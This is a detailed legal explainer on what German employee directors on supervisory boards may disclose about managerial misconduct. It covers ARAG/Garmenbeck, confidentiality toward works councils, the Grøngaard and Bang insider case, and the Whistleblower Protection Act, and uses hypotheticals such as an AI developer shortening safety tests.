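Once a manager has cost the company money, the supervisory board as a whole has a stricter obligation, which the Federal Court of Justice set out in ARAG/Garmenbeck on 21 April 1997.

ARAG, a legal-expenses insurer, and its subsidiaries did business with Garmenbeck, a company with little more than a letterbox address, whose director was an electrician with several criminal convictions. Garmenbeck borrowed money at far above market rates and lent it out at below-market rates. It covered the losses by constantly expanding, like a pyramid scheme, until it collapsed in early 1990. An ARAG subsidiary had lent Garmenbeck money raised from banks, and ARAG had to repay the banks. A reinsurer's guarantee should have secured the deal, but it was not in place when Garmenbeck's director got access to the funds.

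Some members of ARAG's supervisory board put the damage at more than 80 million marks and wanted the company to claim compensation from its chief executive. The board refused in June 1992 and again in June 1993, so the members asked the courts to declare both decisions void. They won in the first court but lost on appeal, where the judges gave the board wide discretion over whether to sue. The Federal Court rejected that view and set out a two-stage test for deciding whether to sue.

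The board must first examine whether the company has a claim, how risky a lawsuit would be and whether the manager could pay. It does not have to be certain of winning. The judges said that managers need broad freedom to take business risks and make mistakes, so a manager without a "lucky hand" may deserve to be replaced but does not owe damages for that reason. A manager becomes liable by clearly overstepping the limits of responsible business conduct or breaching a duty in some other way. A court can review the board's assessment in full, as it would anyone else's view of whether a claim exists.

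If the claim looks likely to succeed, the board must normally pursue it. It may decline only in exceptional cases, when the company has weighty interests in not suing that are at least roughly equal to the reasons for suing. The board can consider the company's public reputation, disruption to the managers' work and staff morale, but generally not sympathy for a long-serving manager. The judges left room for mercy where the breach was not very serious, the loss was fairly small and the consequences for the manager would be drastic. A chief executive who had padded one taxi bill might benefit from this, but hardly one who had filed false expense claims for years.

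The court sent the case back without deciding whether ARAG's chief executive was liable, because the appeal judges had not established the facts needed for any assessment.

The ruling gives an employee director an answer to a chair who says that suing the chief executive would embarrass the company. The law recognises embarrassment as a factor, but the chair must still show that it weighs as much as the reasons for recovering the money. The board also cannot give up the claim on its own, because the company may normally waive or settle it only after three years, with the approval of the shareholders' meeting and without an objection from holders of a tenth of the share capital.

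However, the ruling covers only losses to the company. If an AI developer's managers rush out a dangerous model and it sells well, the company may have no loss to claim for, even if the public bears a serious risk. The judges also distinguished claims for past damage from forward-looking decisions, and accepted that the board has business discretion when it appoints or dismisses managers and when it decides on consent requirements. Those powers matter most when conduct is lawful but dangerous.

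### An unhelpful chair, a closed committee

A chair who is close to the chief executive can do a lot of damage without openly breaking any rule. The chair leads the meetings and is the first to receive the managers' reports on important events, which the other members may not hear about until the next meeting. A member who demands a meeting has to give the chair reasons, and the chair could pass these on to the chief executive. That may breach the chair's duty of confidentiality, but the chief executive may already have used the warning to get rid of evidence such as receipts.

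The employee director can reduce this risk by telling several members at once, so that the chair is not the only person who knows. The vice-chair is a natural ally if the employee directors chose that person, but has the chair's powers only when the chair is unable to act, not when the chair merely disagrees. The main safeguard is the right to call a meeting under section 110, which lets the director put the matter to the board but does not guarantee majority support.

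The board may also refer the expense claims to a committee on which the director does not sit. The Act, as reproduced in LawEuro's *Supervisory board. Constitution of the stock corporation* (2021), lets other members attend a committee's meetings unless the chair of the supervisory board decides otherwise, so an unfriendly chair can keep the director out. But the committee must report regularly to the full board, and a committee member may tell the excluded director what happened, since no secrecy applies between them. The board cannot delegate a manager's dismissal or the decision to impose consent requirements. A committee can therefore delay these decisions and shape the evidence that the full board sees, but it cannot make them itself.

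### After a lost vote

ARAG/Garmenbeck also established that an outvoted member can ask a court to declare the board's decision void. The judges reasoned that members share responsibility for the lawfulness of the board's decisions and have a right to oppose unlawful ones, first in the discussion and then, if that fails, in court. They rejected the company's argument that members could sue only over violations of their own rights to take part in the board's work, or where the board refused to carry out the shareholders' decision to sue.

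This works against a decision that breaks the law or the company's articles, such as an unjustified refusal to pursue a strong claim. It works poorly against a decision that is merely unwise. An employee director who wanted the chief executive dismissed or the model release delayed would have to show that the board had exceeded its business discretion.

Suing the managers directly is harder still. Lawyers generally read the Federal Court's 1988 ruling on the carmaker Opel as denying individual supervisory board members a general right to sue the managers over how they run the company. Supervision belongs to the board as a body, and an outvoted member cannot take over that role by going to court alone. A member whom the managers refuse a report can probably still sue for it, because the right to the report is the member's own. The two rulings fit together reasonably well, since the outvoted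 member's dispute is with the board's decision and the member may challenge that decision.

The shareholders can sometimes act when the supervisory board will not. A shareholders' meeting can decide to pursue claims against managers, as ARAG's did in 1994 and 1995, although the managers contested the decisions. But a dominant shareholder may be involved in the misconduct. In *II ZR 214/21*, a 2023 judgment, the BGH held that a controlling company could not vote on claims over breaches it had instigated for its own benefit. The shareholders' resolution rejecting the claims was therefore void.

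The outvoted employee director would struggle to start any of this. Shareholders who sit on neither board are outsiders, so the director cannot simply send them the evidence. Calling a shareholders' meeting requires a majority of the supervisory board, which the director has just failed to win.

The director should at least make sure that the minutes record the objection and the vote. Some lawyers think this is enough to avoid personal liability for the majority's decision. The ARAG judges mentioned that view but did not rule on it. The Act requires the minutes to give the main content of the discussion, and every member can demand a copy. The director cannot keep a private file of company documents for later, because the Federal Court has held that members must return them when their term ends, even though the company can still sue them over their time in office. The ruling came in a 2008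 case against an employee director, reported in Hengeler Mueller's *Supervisory Board Members Obliged to Return Documentation* (2008).

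## Telling the works council, the union, advisers and the workforce

An employee director who has lost the vote on the chief executive's expense claims may want to tell the works council next. German courts treat the works council as an outsider to the supervisory board. They do so even though many employee directors chair the council or help to run it, and its other members have a legal duty to keep business secrets and a strong interest in how the company is run.

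### The one-way rule

Section 79 of the Works Constitution Act forbids works council members to reveal or exploit business secrets that they learn through their office, if the employer has expressly declared them secret. The ban does not apply when they talk to each other, to the works councils for the whole company or group, or to the employee directors. No statute contains a matching exception that lets employee directors tell the works council what they know.

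Köstler reports that most legal writers conclude that employee directors must keep board secrets from the works council. They argue that parliament made an exception allowing works council members to share secrets with employee directors, and could have allowed the reverse if it had wanted to. They also say that informing the works council is the managers' job, which a single director should not take over. The law allows the same person to sit on both the board and the works council, and these writers expect such a person to put loyalty to the company first and stay silent.

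Köstler doubts that parliament left out the second exception on purpose, given how the codetermination statutes came about. He also relies on freedom of expression. The duty of secrecy may limit that freedom, but under the Federal Constitutional Court's case law, judges must interpret the limit in light of the freedom it restricts. He also cites a regional labour court in Mannheim, which pointed out in 1930 that the employer owed the works council information anyway.

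He is right that a works council is a much more discreet audience than the whole workforce, but section 79 leaves gaps. It covers business secrets but not other confidential information, and it applies only after an express warning from the employer. If a director repeated a colleague's unguarded remark from the boardroom, the works council members might have no duty under section 79 to keep it secret. Köstler suggests that directors who pass something on could give the secrecy warning themselves, but because the statute refers to a warning from the employer, it is doubtful that a director's warning would have the same legal effect.

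The rule is more useful for getting information to the board. If a clerk in the accounts department finds the false expense claims and tells the works council, the council can tell an employee director. The director can then show the evidence to the rest of the supervisory board, and nobody has breached section 79. A director who first hears about the claims as a works council member can probably keep discussing them with the council, since the knowledge did not come from the board. The director would be wise to keep a dated note of that first conversation as proof.

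### The man who told his works council about a takeover

The leading case concerns an employee director who also sat on the works council. His supervisory board learned of a planned takeover of a company and was expressly told that the plan was secret. He told the works council about it.

On 7 November 2006 the higher regional court in Stuttgart removed him from the supervisory board. His employer also tried to dismiss him without notice, and the Federal Labour Court ruled on that dispute on 23 October 2008. The judges said that an employee director must in principle keep confidential information from the works council, even if the director is a member of it. They were inclined to think that such a breach could justify dismissal, but did not decide the point. The court rejected the dismissal as disproportionate because he had already lost his board seat and so could not repeat the breach.

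He therefore kept his job partly because he had lost his board seat. A director still on the board could not use that argument.

Köstler points out that the court's statement about works councils did not affect the result, since the dismissal would have failed either way. It is still the clearest statement by a high court on the question, and the union side has adjusted to it. Leuchters and Gieseke, writing for the same foundation thirteen years after Köstler, tell new board members that they may not discuss confidential matters with the works council.

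Union-side lawyers have criticised the ruling on several grounds. Köstler objects that the labour judges did not address the Bayer ruling, under which the company's interest can require a discussion outside the board in a closed circle. He also thinks it is artificial to treat one conversation as both a breach of the board office and a separate breach of the employment contract. The second objection matters a good deal to employee directors, who can lose their jobs at the company over a leak, while shareholders' directors have no such job to lose.

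Julia Cuntz of the metalworkers' union IG Metall and Sebastian Sick of the Hans Böckler Foundation make a more practical criticism in a 2010 article that Köstler reprints. They say the court overlooked how much managers should already be telling the works council through a body called the economic committee. In their view, the economic committee should discuss almost everything the supervisory board should, except personnel matters, long-term strategy and early negotiations over buying or selling companies. The last exception covers a takeover that is still under negotiation, so their argument may not have helped the man in this case.

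The Federal Labour Court left open whether an employee director may give the works council missing information when the employer has seriously breached its own duty to inform the council. According to Köstler, many writers would allow it, at least as a last resort.

If this exception exists, it would suit some kinds of misconduct much better than others. Managers must tell the works council about a planned site closure, so if they hid one, a director who had first pressed them to comply would have a decent argument for disclosing it. Managers do not normally have to report the chief executive's dinners to the works council, so the exception would not help a director who disclosed those. If an AI developer decided to cut short the safety tests on a new model, the exception might apply, depending on whether the decision changed the staff's own work or put their jobs at risk. In all these situations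 the director would risk losing their seat, because the law is unsettled.

### Why a town council may hear what a works council may not

German company law lets some directors report to the people who put them on the board. Sections 394 and 395 of the Stock Corporation Act cover directors who sit on a board at the request of a public body, such as a town that owns shares in the local electricity company. These directors may pass confidential information to the public body to the extent that they have a duty to report to it.

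The director's duty to report needs a proper legal basis, such as a statute. The law firm SZA stresses that being a civil servant bound by the town's instructions is not enough. Section 395 extends the duty of secrecy to people who manage the public body's shareholding or audit the company on its behalf. In the translation reproduced by LawEuro (2021), they must keep secret what they learn from the director's reports, except for communications they make in an official capacity.

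Landesanwaltschaft Bayern (2025), the office that represents the state of Bavaria in court, summarises a court's reasoning on the municipal code of North Rhine-Westphalia, which requires such directors to report. The court held that the code is compatible with section 394 and found nothing in that section that rules out a large group of recipients, such as an entire town council. The law on how local authorities are organised determines who receives the report, but all recipients must be people whom section 395 binds to secrecy.

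So a large group of local politicians may hear things that a works council may not, which makes it harder to defend the one-way rule by saying that works councils are too big to keep a secret. The rule's defenders have a better argument, which is that parliament knows how to write an exception for directors who answer to someone outside the board, and wrote one for public bodies but not for employees or private investors. On balance, the comparison seems a stronger reason to change the law than to read the present law differently. Parliament could build on section 395, which already passes the duty of secrecy to whoever receives the information.

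### Lawyers, auditors and union experts

A director who is unsure whether the receipts prove fraud, or whether they are secret, may ask an expert. The Bayer judges accepted that a board member may need outside expert advice before an important decision, as long as the member chooses an adviser who will not pass on or misuse the information.

An adviser cannot take over a director's work, because the Stock Corporation Act requires board members to do it themselves. Under the Federal Court of Justice's 1982 Hertie ruling, each member must also have a minimum level of knowledge or acquire it after the election. An accountant may explain why an invoice looks odd, but the director has to decide what to do about it.

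Hardly anyone disputes that a director may consult a lawyer or an auditor, because both have a statutory duty of professional secrecy. Leuchters and Gieseke add that such advisers do not usually need to promise confidentiality separately. If the chief executive is the suspect, the company's own lawyers are a poor choice because they work for the managers.

Legal writers disagree about advisers who have no statutory duty of secrecy. Köstler follows the German Corporate Governance Code, under which board members were to make sure that any staff they involved kept the same secrecy as they did. He says the director should bind the adviser to secrecy by an express contract, and he accepts experts from unions and related institutions on that condition. If the adviser leaks, the director may be liable under section 831 of the Civil Code, which makes people answer for those they use to carry out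 a task. The director has a defence if he or she chose and supervised the adviser carefully.

This permission covers little beyond advice. A director may ask a union's company-law expert whether the board has to investigate the expense claims. The permission does not cover sending the receipts to the union's executive committee so that it can plan a campaign, even if the director is a union official. The director can also limit the risk by leaving out names. A lawyer often doesn't need to know who the manager is, or which company is involved, to say what the board must do about "a manager" who has filed "false claims".

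Employee directors elsewhere in a corporate group might also be able to help. Köstler thinks the interest of the group allows employee directors on its various supervisory boards to talk to each other. Leuchters and Gieseke are stricter, and say information from a subsidiary's supervisory board should reach the parent's supervisory board through the two companies' managers. That channel is reasonable for ordinary business, but it does not work if the subsidiary's managers are under suspicion.

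### Grøngaard and Bang

If the company is listed, the director also has to consider the law on inside information, meaning precise, unpublished information that would be likely to move the share price significantly if made public. The best-known case on employee directors, *Grongaard & Bang* (2005), came from Denmark, and the European Court of Justice's judgment sets out the facts in detail.

Knud Grøngaard was a staff-elected member of the board of RealDanmark, a listed financial company with almost 7,000 employees. He also represented his union, Finansforbundet, on a liaison committee with the RealDanmark group. Allan Bang was the union's general secretary.

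| Date in 2000 | Event |
|---|---|
| 23 August | After an extraordinary board meeting, Grøngaard tells Bang about a plan to open merger talks with Danske Bank |
| 28 August to 4 September | Bang tells his two deputies and a colleague in the union's secretariat |
| 31 August | The colleague buys RealDanmark shares for about EUR 48,000 |
| 18 and 22 September | Grøngaard attends meetings of the board and the liaison committee on the details of the merger |
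| 26 September | Grøngaard and Bang discuss the timetable and an expected rise of 60% to 70% in the share price |
| 27 and 28 September | Bang gives the head of the secretariat and the same colleague further information, including the expected date and exchange ratio |
| 29 September | The colleague buys more shares for about EUR 214,000 |
| 2 October | The companies announce the merger, and RealDanmark's shares rise by about 65% |
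| 2 and 3 October | The colleague sells all the shares, for a total profit of about EUR 180,000 |

The colleague received a six-month prison sentence for insider dealing. Prosecutors also charged Grøngaard and Bang, who were not accused of trading, with disclosing inside information, which carried a maximum penalty of 18 months in prison. The Copenhagen District Court asked the European Court of Justice how to interpret the 1989 EU directive behind the Danish law.

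The directive prohibited disclosure except in the normal course of a person's employment, profession or duties. The European Court of Justice read this exception narrowly, because the ban exists to limit the number of people who could trade on what they know. It allowed disclosure only if it was closely linked to the person's duties, "strictly necessary" for them, and proportionate.

The test applies again each time someone passes the information on. Even if Grøngaard was entitled to tell Bang, Bang needed his own justification for telling each of his colleagues. The judges wrote that news of a merger between listed companies is generally particularly sensitive, and that every further disclosure increases the risk of misuse. The colleague's trades are an example of such misuse.

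The judges left it to the Danish courts to decide whether Grøngaard had broken the law, because national law largely determines what an employee director's normal duties include.

Two Danish courts convicted him and fined him 5,000 kroner, but the Supreme Court acquitted him on 14 May 2009. According to the law firm Gorrissen Federspiel's *The duty of secrecy of employee representatives* (2010), the judges held that an employee director can generally discuss a merger that matters to the employees with the chair of their union. Grøngaard and Bang had needed to decide what position to take on the merger, which would affect 20,000 of the union's 50,000 members and could eliminate up to 3,500 jobs.

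The judges also found it reasonably justifiable that Grøngaard had passed on the exchange ratio between the two companies' shares. This is the least convincing part of the ruling. A union leader clearly needs to know about 3,500 jobs, but it is harder to see why the exchange ratio was strictly necessary for protecting them, especially when that figure is so useful to someone who wants to trade. Cuntz and Sick, who consider the EU test too narrow, welcome the Danish reading as pragmatic, but a court in another country might be stricter.

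Gorrissen Federspiel infer that a Danish employee director may consult the union if the issue is of significant importance to employees and the conversation helps the director look after employees' interests. They do not think the ruling allows consultation on every subject, and they expect stricter requirements at listed companies. They also doubt that a company can extend the duty of secrecy just by banning all disclosure of what the board hears.

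The Danish ruling protects a director who speaks to the union about the employees' own interests, which leadership misconduct does not always threaten. An accounting fraud that threatened to bankrupt the company would probably meet the first condition, because it would put everyone's job at risk. One executive's false expense claims might not meet it, and neither might a rushed release of an AI model that endangered the public but not the staff's jobs.

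### The rule under the Market Abuse Regulation

The EU's Market Abuse Regulation has governed inside information since July 2016 and applies directly in every member state. Article 10 prohibits disclosing inside information to anyone else, except in the normal exercise of an employment, a profession or duties. The 1989 directive used nearly the same wording, so an employee director should assume that the strict test from Grøngaard and Bang still applies.

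Evidence of misconduct can be inside information. Proof that a listed company invented its profits would move the share price. False expense claims may move it too, if they are likely to force out a chief executive whom investors value. Cuntz and Sick advise particular care before the company has announced that a manager is joining or leaving.

For most conversations, the rules on inside information lead to much the same result as the duty of confidentiality. BaFin, the German financial regulator, accepts that people may give inside information to outside advisers, such as lawyers and auditors, who need it for their work. Telling a whole works council is much riskier, because the director would have to show why each member needed to know. Telling a meeting of the workforce would almost never be strictly necessary.

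The managers can release a fact from the company's secrecy, but they cannot exempt a director from the Market Abuse Regulation. A listed company must normally publish inside information as soon as possible if it directly concerns the company, although it can delay under certain conditions. An employee director can therefore argue in the boardroom that the company has to announce the misconduct itself, which would also make it known to the staff.

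### What a director may tell the staff

An employee director can tell the workforce a fair amount without revealing the board's secrets. Most legal writers think the duty of secrecy applies even more clearly towards the workforce than towards the works council. Köstler does not argue for sharing secrets with the staff, and he concedes that a fact is no longer secret once they have heard it. But he thinks employees need to see what their directors are doing on the board, and that directors can usually show them without revealing secrets.

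Employee directors usually report to the workforce at a works meeting, an assembly of employees that the works council calls. The works council can invite directors to speak there about their work on the board, even if they come from outside the establishment. Directors can also use notice boards, letters and newsletters. Cuntz and Sick say that directors may report in general terms on what the board discussed and decided, provided they leave out confidential details. They say that personnel matters are always confidential and that directors should never hand over board papers. They also suggest that the employee directors discuss after each board meeting what they can tell their colleagues.

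Managers have sometimes tried to stop even reports that reveal no secrets. Köstler describes an attempt at Volkswagen to stop IG Metall's members on the supervisory board from distributing leaflets. Several legal opinions were meant to support the attempt. One, from 1980, was by the judge who had presided over the Bayer case and later became president of the Federal Court of Justice. He found the leaflets unobjectionable as long as they did not publish company secrets. His opinion did not bind the courts, but few people were better placed to interpret the Bayer ruling.

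Opponents of such leaflets argue that it is the managers' job to inform the staff, or that regular bulletins put improper pressure on the supervisory board. Some have called the leaflets election campaigning. Köstler replies that directors have good reason to explain themselves to a workforce that can vote them out. That seems right as long as readers cannot work out a secret from the leaflet.

In 1985, a local court in Munich considered a request to remove an employee director who had spoken at several works meetings. The court counted in the director's favour that only people in the company had received the information, and added that a works council member could feel a particular responsibility for the employees' interests. Köstler cites the case to show that a court should remove a director only for a clear and serious breach.

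The Munich ruling treats disclosure to a limited audience as less serious, but not as permitted. The director in the Stuttgart case told an even smaller group, the works council, and still lost his seat, perhaps because he had revealed a takeover plan after being expressly warned that it was secret. A director who relies on the Munich ruling should therefore consider how sensitive the information is, and whether anyone has marked it as secret, before considering the size of the audience.

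In another dispute, a company sought an injunction after an employee director had spoken at several works meetings. The Stuttgart regional court objected that the information could hardly still be secret. This argument helps a director fight an order to stop talking, but it doesn't protect them from the consequences of what they have already said.

Lawful reporting of this kind is a poor way to raise the alarm about misconduct, because the subject alone can give the secret away. Staff would learn nearly everything from "the board discussed the chief executive's expenses" and almost nothing from a vaguer statement such as "the board discussed internal controls". A director can speak more freely about general policy. At an AI developer, an employee director could tell a works meeting that the board ought to approve every major model release, and explain why, if the employee side was already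 known to hold this position. Saying it for the first time the day after managers had presented a secret plan to shorten the tests would be a strong hint about that plan.

### Open questions in the economic committee

Some information can reach the works council through the economic committee without anyone disclosing what was said in the boardroom. The committee discusses the company's economic affairs with the managers and then reports to the works council. Leuchters and Gieseke recommend that at least one employee director always sit on the committee.

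The director asks the managers about a subject that has come up on the supervisory board, and the managers' answer gives the works council its own source. The question must not let listeners infer the secret, so it should be open. For example, the director could probably safely ask how the company checks senior managers' expenses, at least if the committee regularly asks about controls, but not whether anyone checked the March trip to Lisbon. At an AI developer, the director could ask which safety tests the company plans before its next release and how long they will take.

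Leuchters and Gieseke suggest that the works council meet first, then the employee directors among themselves, then the supervisory board, and soon afterwards the economic committee, which can report back to the works council. Köstler adds that the committee must report promptly and completely, and that it cannot just send its minutes because the works council has to be able to ask questions. He also recommends that the committee work from a standard list of questions, which also keeps any single question from standing out.

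The managers can refuse to answer if answering would endanger business secrets, although a conciliation board can review the refusal. Cuntz and Sick also do not expect the committee to cover personnel matters, so it is unlikely to hear much about one executive's expenses. It is better suited to plans that affect the whole company.

The bigger weakness is that the answers come from the managers, who may be hiding something. But a false answer can be useful to the director. Suppose the managers tell the economic committee that the safety tests will run for their full three months, when the board papers show three weeks. The director is still not allowed to correct them in front of the committee, but can report the false answer to the supervisory board and ask it to make the managers correct it. If the managers refuse, they may have committed the kind of serious breach of their information duties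 for which the Federal Labour Court left an exception open.

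## Going to an authority, going public or resigning

In the 1980s, two employee directors contacted the Federal Cartel Office, which enforces German competition law, about some of their company's activities. They did not tell the rest of the supervisory board. In a decision reported in 1987, the regional court in Frankfurt invoked "trusting cooperation in the supervisory board". Köstler discusses the case alongside other disputes over removing directors and warns against that formula.

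A charge of going behind colleagues' backs is difficult for a director to answer. A director accused of revealing a secret can reply that the information was not secret, or that the company's interest required disclosure, but neither reply helps much against this charge.

The court's concern has some merit, because a supervisory board cannot stop unlawful conduct if the members who know about it tell only an authority. But telling the board can also warn the managers. Köstler adds that the law deliberately put people with opposing interests on the board, and that courts should consider this before removing a member. Members of such a board can cooperate without agreeing on everything or always acting together.

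Ordinary employees gradually got more protection. In 2001 the Federal Constitutional Court held that people who give evidence to prosecutors should not normally lose their jobs for it, unless they knowingly or recklessly give false information. The Federal Labour Court was more cautious in 2003. It expected employees to try to solve the problem internally first, except in cases such as serious offences or offences by the employer itself, and it also considered their motives. An employee director could use these arguments, but they came from employment law and did not directly apply to a charge of breaching a board member's duties.

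### What the Whistleblower Directive changed

Article 4 of the EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive (Directive 2019/1937) protects people who learn of breaches through their work. It expressly includes members of a company's "administrative, management or supervisory body", even non-executive ones. An employee director who also works for the company is therefore covered both as a worker and as a board member, while a union official on the same board is covered as a board member.

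Article 21 provides that people who report under the Directive do not breach any restriction on disclosure and incur no liability for the report, as long as they had reasonable grounds to believe it was necessary to reveal a breach. This protection expressly covers lawsuits over breach of secrecy and the disclosure of trade secrets. Member states may still protect classified information, the secrecy of judges' deliberations, and legal and medical privilege. The Directive has no similar exception for boardroom secrecy.

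Member states had to put these rules into national law by December 2021, but Germany was late. Parliament had passed an earlier version in December 2022, but the Bundesrat, which represents the states, withheld its consent, according to the bill that led to the German act, the Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes für einen besseren Schutz hinweisgebender Personen* (2023). The new version became law after the two chambers negotiated a compromise, and most of it took effect on 2 July 2023. The European Court of Justice later ordered Germany to pay €34 million for the delay.

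### Who the German act covers

Section 1 of the German Whistleblower Protection Act (Hinweisgeberschutzgesetz) covers any natural person who has obtained information about violations in connection with his or her professional activity, apart from certain civil servants and judges. The act does not name supervisory board members, but a seat on the board fits this wording reasonably well. German courts must also interpret the act, as far as its wording allows, in line with the Directive, which does name these members.

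The act's definition of employees is narrower and does not include board members as such. A company must open its internal reporting office to its own employees and to temporary agency workers, but can choose whether to open it to other people who deal with the company (Gerdemann and Johnson 2024, *Praxishandbuch Hinweisgeberschutzgesetz (HinSchG)*). A union official on the board may therefore have no right to use the office, but can still go to a public authority.

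The violation must have taken place at an organisation where the person works or used to work, or one with which they have or had professional contact. An employee director can therefore report wrongdoing at a subsidiary or supplier they deal with through their job or board seat. Former directors, including those who resigned, are also covered.

A director does not need to be certain of a violation to report it. According to the Deutscher Bundestag, the act covers well-founded suspicions as well as knowledge, and violations that are very likely to happen as well as those that already have. It also covers attempts at concealment. So a director can report a plan to falsify next month's accounts, but not a vague worry that the finance department might do so.

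### Which violations count

Section 2 of the act lists many violations and goes further than the Directive, which covers only certain areas of EU law. *Die Umsetzung der Whistleblowing-Richtlinie durch das Hinweisgeberschutzgesetz* (Giesen, Junker and Rieble, 2023), a volume of conference papers on the act, endorses the German decision to go further. Otherwise, an employee could have been protected for reporting a breach of a labelling rule but not for reporting a serious fraud.

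The act covers all criminal offences. It also covers offences punishable by an administrative fine if the rule broken protects life, health, or the rights of employees and their representative bodies. It lists other areas of law in which any violation counts, including product safety, environmental protection, data protection, competition, company taxation and the accounts of listed companies.

| Conduct | Most relevant part of section 2 | Covered? |
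|---|---|---|
| The chief executive files false expense claims | Criminal offences | Yes |
| Managers fix prices with a competitor | Competition law | Yes |
| Managers of a listed company invent profits | Accounting rules and criminal offences | Yes |
| Managers conceal a dangerous defect at a plant | Rules protecting life and health | Usually |
| Managers lie to the economic committee | Rules protecting employees' representatives | Probably |
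| The chief executive buys a company without the board's required consent | None, unless the purchase is also an offence | Usually not |
| An AI developer's managers shorten safety tests that no law requires | None | No |

The economic committee appears in the table because section 121 of the Works Constitution Act allows a fine when an employer gives certain information to employee bodies falsely, incompletely or late. Giesen and colleagues report that the government's explanation of the whistleblower act names section 121 as an example of a rule that protects employees' representatives. If managers promise the committee three months of safety tests but plan only three weeks, the shorter tests may be lawful, but the false answer may be unlawful if the test schedule is among the economic matters they must disclose to the committee. The director could then report the false answer and, as far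 as necessary, the schedule that proves it. If the managers had openly refused to answer because the schedule was a business secret, the director would have a much weaker case.

For an ordinary supervisory board, the largest gap in the protection of reports concerns breaches of duty to the company. Buying another company without the board's required consent may be a criminal breach of trust if it was an abuse of power that caused the buyer a loss. If it was not an offence, a board member probably cannot make a protected report about it, even though the board might have good reason to dismiss the chief executive. The board can deal with such a breach itself, so the gap is serious mainly when most of its members do not want to know about it.

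Dangerous but lawful conduct is harder to bring within the act. Under section 3, a violation includes formally lawful conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule on the list. Giesen and colleagues add that merely unethical conduct is not enough, so the director needs to identify a rule whose purpose the managers are defeating. However great the danger, the act offers no protection if no rule on the list deals with it.

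### Which secrets a report may include

Section 5 excludes certain secrets from the act altogether, including information about national security or the state's essential security interests, most classified material, and information that judges, lawyers and doctors must keep secret because of their profession. A person may still report a criminal offence involving material at the lowest level of classification, but only to the company's internal office, and only if the company runs that office itself.

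Section 5 rarely matters for most manufacturers, but it could matter a good deal to an AI developer that works for the armed forces or an intelligence agency. If the managers deceived the defence ministry about how reliable a model was, the evidence might be mostly material that section 5 excludes. The director would then need a lawyer with the right security clearance before sending anything outside the board.

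Section 6 covers other secrets and is probably the most important provision for an employee director. It allows people to disclose trade secrets, and information protected by a contractual or statutory duty of secrecy, to the competent reporting office, or to the public if they meet the act's stricter conditions. In either case, they must have sufficient reason to believe that the disclosure is necessary to reveal a violation. Section 6 covers information protected by a board member's duty of secrecy because that duty is statutory. It has long been disputed whether evidence of an offence can be a secret, but the director does not have to prove that it can't, because section 6 permits the disclosure either way.

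The permission covers only what is necessary. In the case of the false expense claims, the director may send the receipts and the board paper in which the chief executive vouched for them. If the same set of papers includes a merger plan, the director should leave it out of the report because it has nothing to do with the expenses.

It is harder to justify reporting a colleague's remark that the board had better not ask about the expenses, because such remarks are normally confidential under the Bayer ruling. But the act also covers information about attempts to conceal violations, so a director who reasonably thinks the remark was part of a cover-up may have grounds to report it. If the colleague was merely being lazy or tactless, the receipts alone should be enough.

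### Where the report has to go

A disclosure is a protected report only if it goes to the right place. Companies with at least 50 employees must have an internal reporting office, which can be a single employee, a team or an outside firm. The act requires the people who run the office to be independent in this work and to keep whistleblowers' identities confidential. They must acknowledge a report within seven days and normally say within another three months what they have done about it.

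Telling the supervisory board does not count as a report to the reporting office. A director who raises the expense claims only at a board meeting may not have the act's protection from reprisals, and would have to rely on the older rule against disadvantaging employee directors because of their board role. A cautious director can tell the board and also send a report to the reporting office.

The main external reporting office is at the Federal Office of Justice. BaFin handles reports on financial regulation, and the Federal Cartel Office handles those on competition law. The two directors in the Frankfurt case went to the Cartel Office, which is now an official recipient of such reports. Directors with evidence of price-fixing could go there today with far more protection.

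A director with evidence of an ordinary crime, such as fraud, is also safer reporting first to the Federal Office of Justice. According to Giesen and colleagues, a report to the public prosecutor or another authority counts as an external report only if that authority forwards the information to the Federal Office of Justice. A director who goes directly to the prosecutor may still have a good defence under the older case law, but gives up the clearer protection of the act.

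The act lets people choose freely between the internal and the external office. The two chambers of parliament added a non-binding recommendation to use the internal office first if it can deal with the violation effectively and the person does not fear reprisals. A director has a sensible reason to use the external office when the suspect is the chief executive, who is ultimately in charge of the people running the internal one.

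Directors still owe the company a duty of care even though they are free to choose which office to report to. The act permits them to tell an authority, but it does not say that they may keep the matter from the supervisory board. A director who reports a fraud to the Federal Office of Justice and then says nothing about it at three board meetings could face a claim for failing to help the board stop it. The director could reply that a warning would have endangered the evidence, which is persuasive for the days before a search of the company's offices but less so with each month that passes. In most cases directors should tell the board, or at least its more trustworthy members, at about the same time as they tell the authority.

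Anonymous reporting gives a board member limited protection. The March 2023 bill would have required reporting offices to handle anonymous reports and set up channels for them. Parliament weakened this in the final compromise, under which offices should handle anonymous reports but do not have to provide special channels. Even with a perfectly anonymous channel, if only twelve people had seen a document and eleven of them had voted to ignore it, they could probably guess who had reported it.

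### Going public

Section 32 sets stricter conditions for telling the public. The director must normally make an external report first, and an internal report is not enough, however long the company ignores it. The director may then go public if the authority takes no suitable action within three months, or six months in complex cases, or does not tell the director about any such action.

The director can skip the external report if they have sufficient reason to believe that there is an immediate or obvious danger to the public interest, for example because of an emergency or a risk of irreversible damage. The same applies if they have sufficient reason to believe that an external report could lead to reprisals, that someone might destroy the evidence, that the authority might be colluding with the offender, or that other special circumstances make effective action by the authority unlikely.

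These exceptions would rarely help a director report a chief executive's false expense claims for restaurant bills, because such claims do not endanger the public. They might help if managers were about to ship a medical device they knew was defective and the authority could not act before patients received it. Section 32 still requires a violation, so a director who fears a catastrophe from a lawful decision cannot use it, even if the damage would be irreversible.

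The act defines going public as making the information available to the public, so a director who wants to speak to a newspaper should first make sure that section 32 applies. Talking to the works council or the union does not fit well under any of the act's headings, because neither is normally a reporting office and telling a few people in confidence does not make the information public. Oddly, a director may therefore sometimes give a journalist information for publication that he or she still may not share privately with the works council.

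### Immunity and protection from reprisals

Under section 33, a person who has used the right channel must also have sufficient reason to believe that the information is true and that it concerns a violation covered by the act. An honest mistake does not end the protection, and Giesen and colleagues conclude that a slightly negligent mistake about the law does not end it either. An employee director who wrongly but reasonably thinks that the chief executive's conduct is criminal is therefore still protected. A person who reports false information deliberately or through gross negligence can owe damages.

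Motives do not matter under the Directive. Giesen and colleagues contrast this with the Federal Labour Court's earlier rulings. The rule helps employee directors, whose motives are easy to attack. The managers might say that the director reported the false expense claims for an advantage in a pay dispute or to win the next election. Even if that were partly true, a report that met the other conditions would remain protected.

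Under section 35, a person who makes a protected report does not breach any restriction on disclosure and is not legally responsible for passing on the information, if they had sufficient reason to believe that doing so was necessary to reveal a violation. For an employee director, this should rule out both damages and prosecution for revealing company secrets. The immunity also covers how the person got the information, unless obtaining it was a crime in itself. Copying a file against company policy is therefore not enough to make the person liable, but breaking into the chief executive's email account very likely would be.

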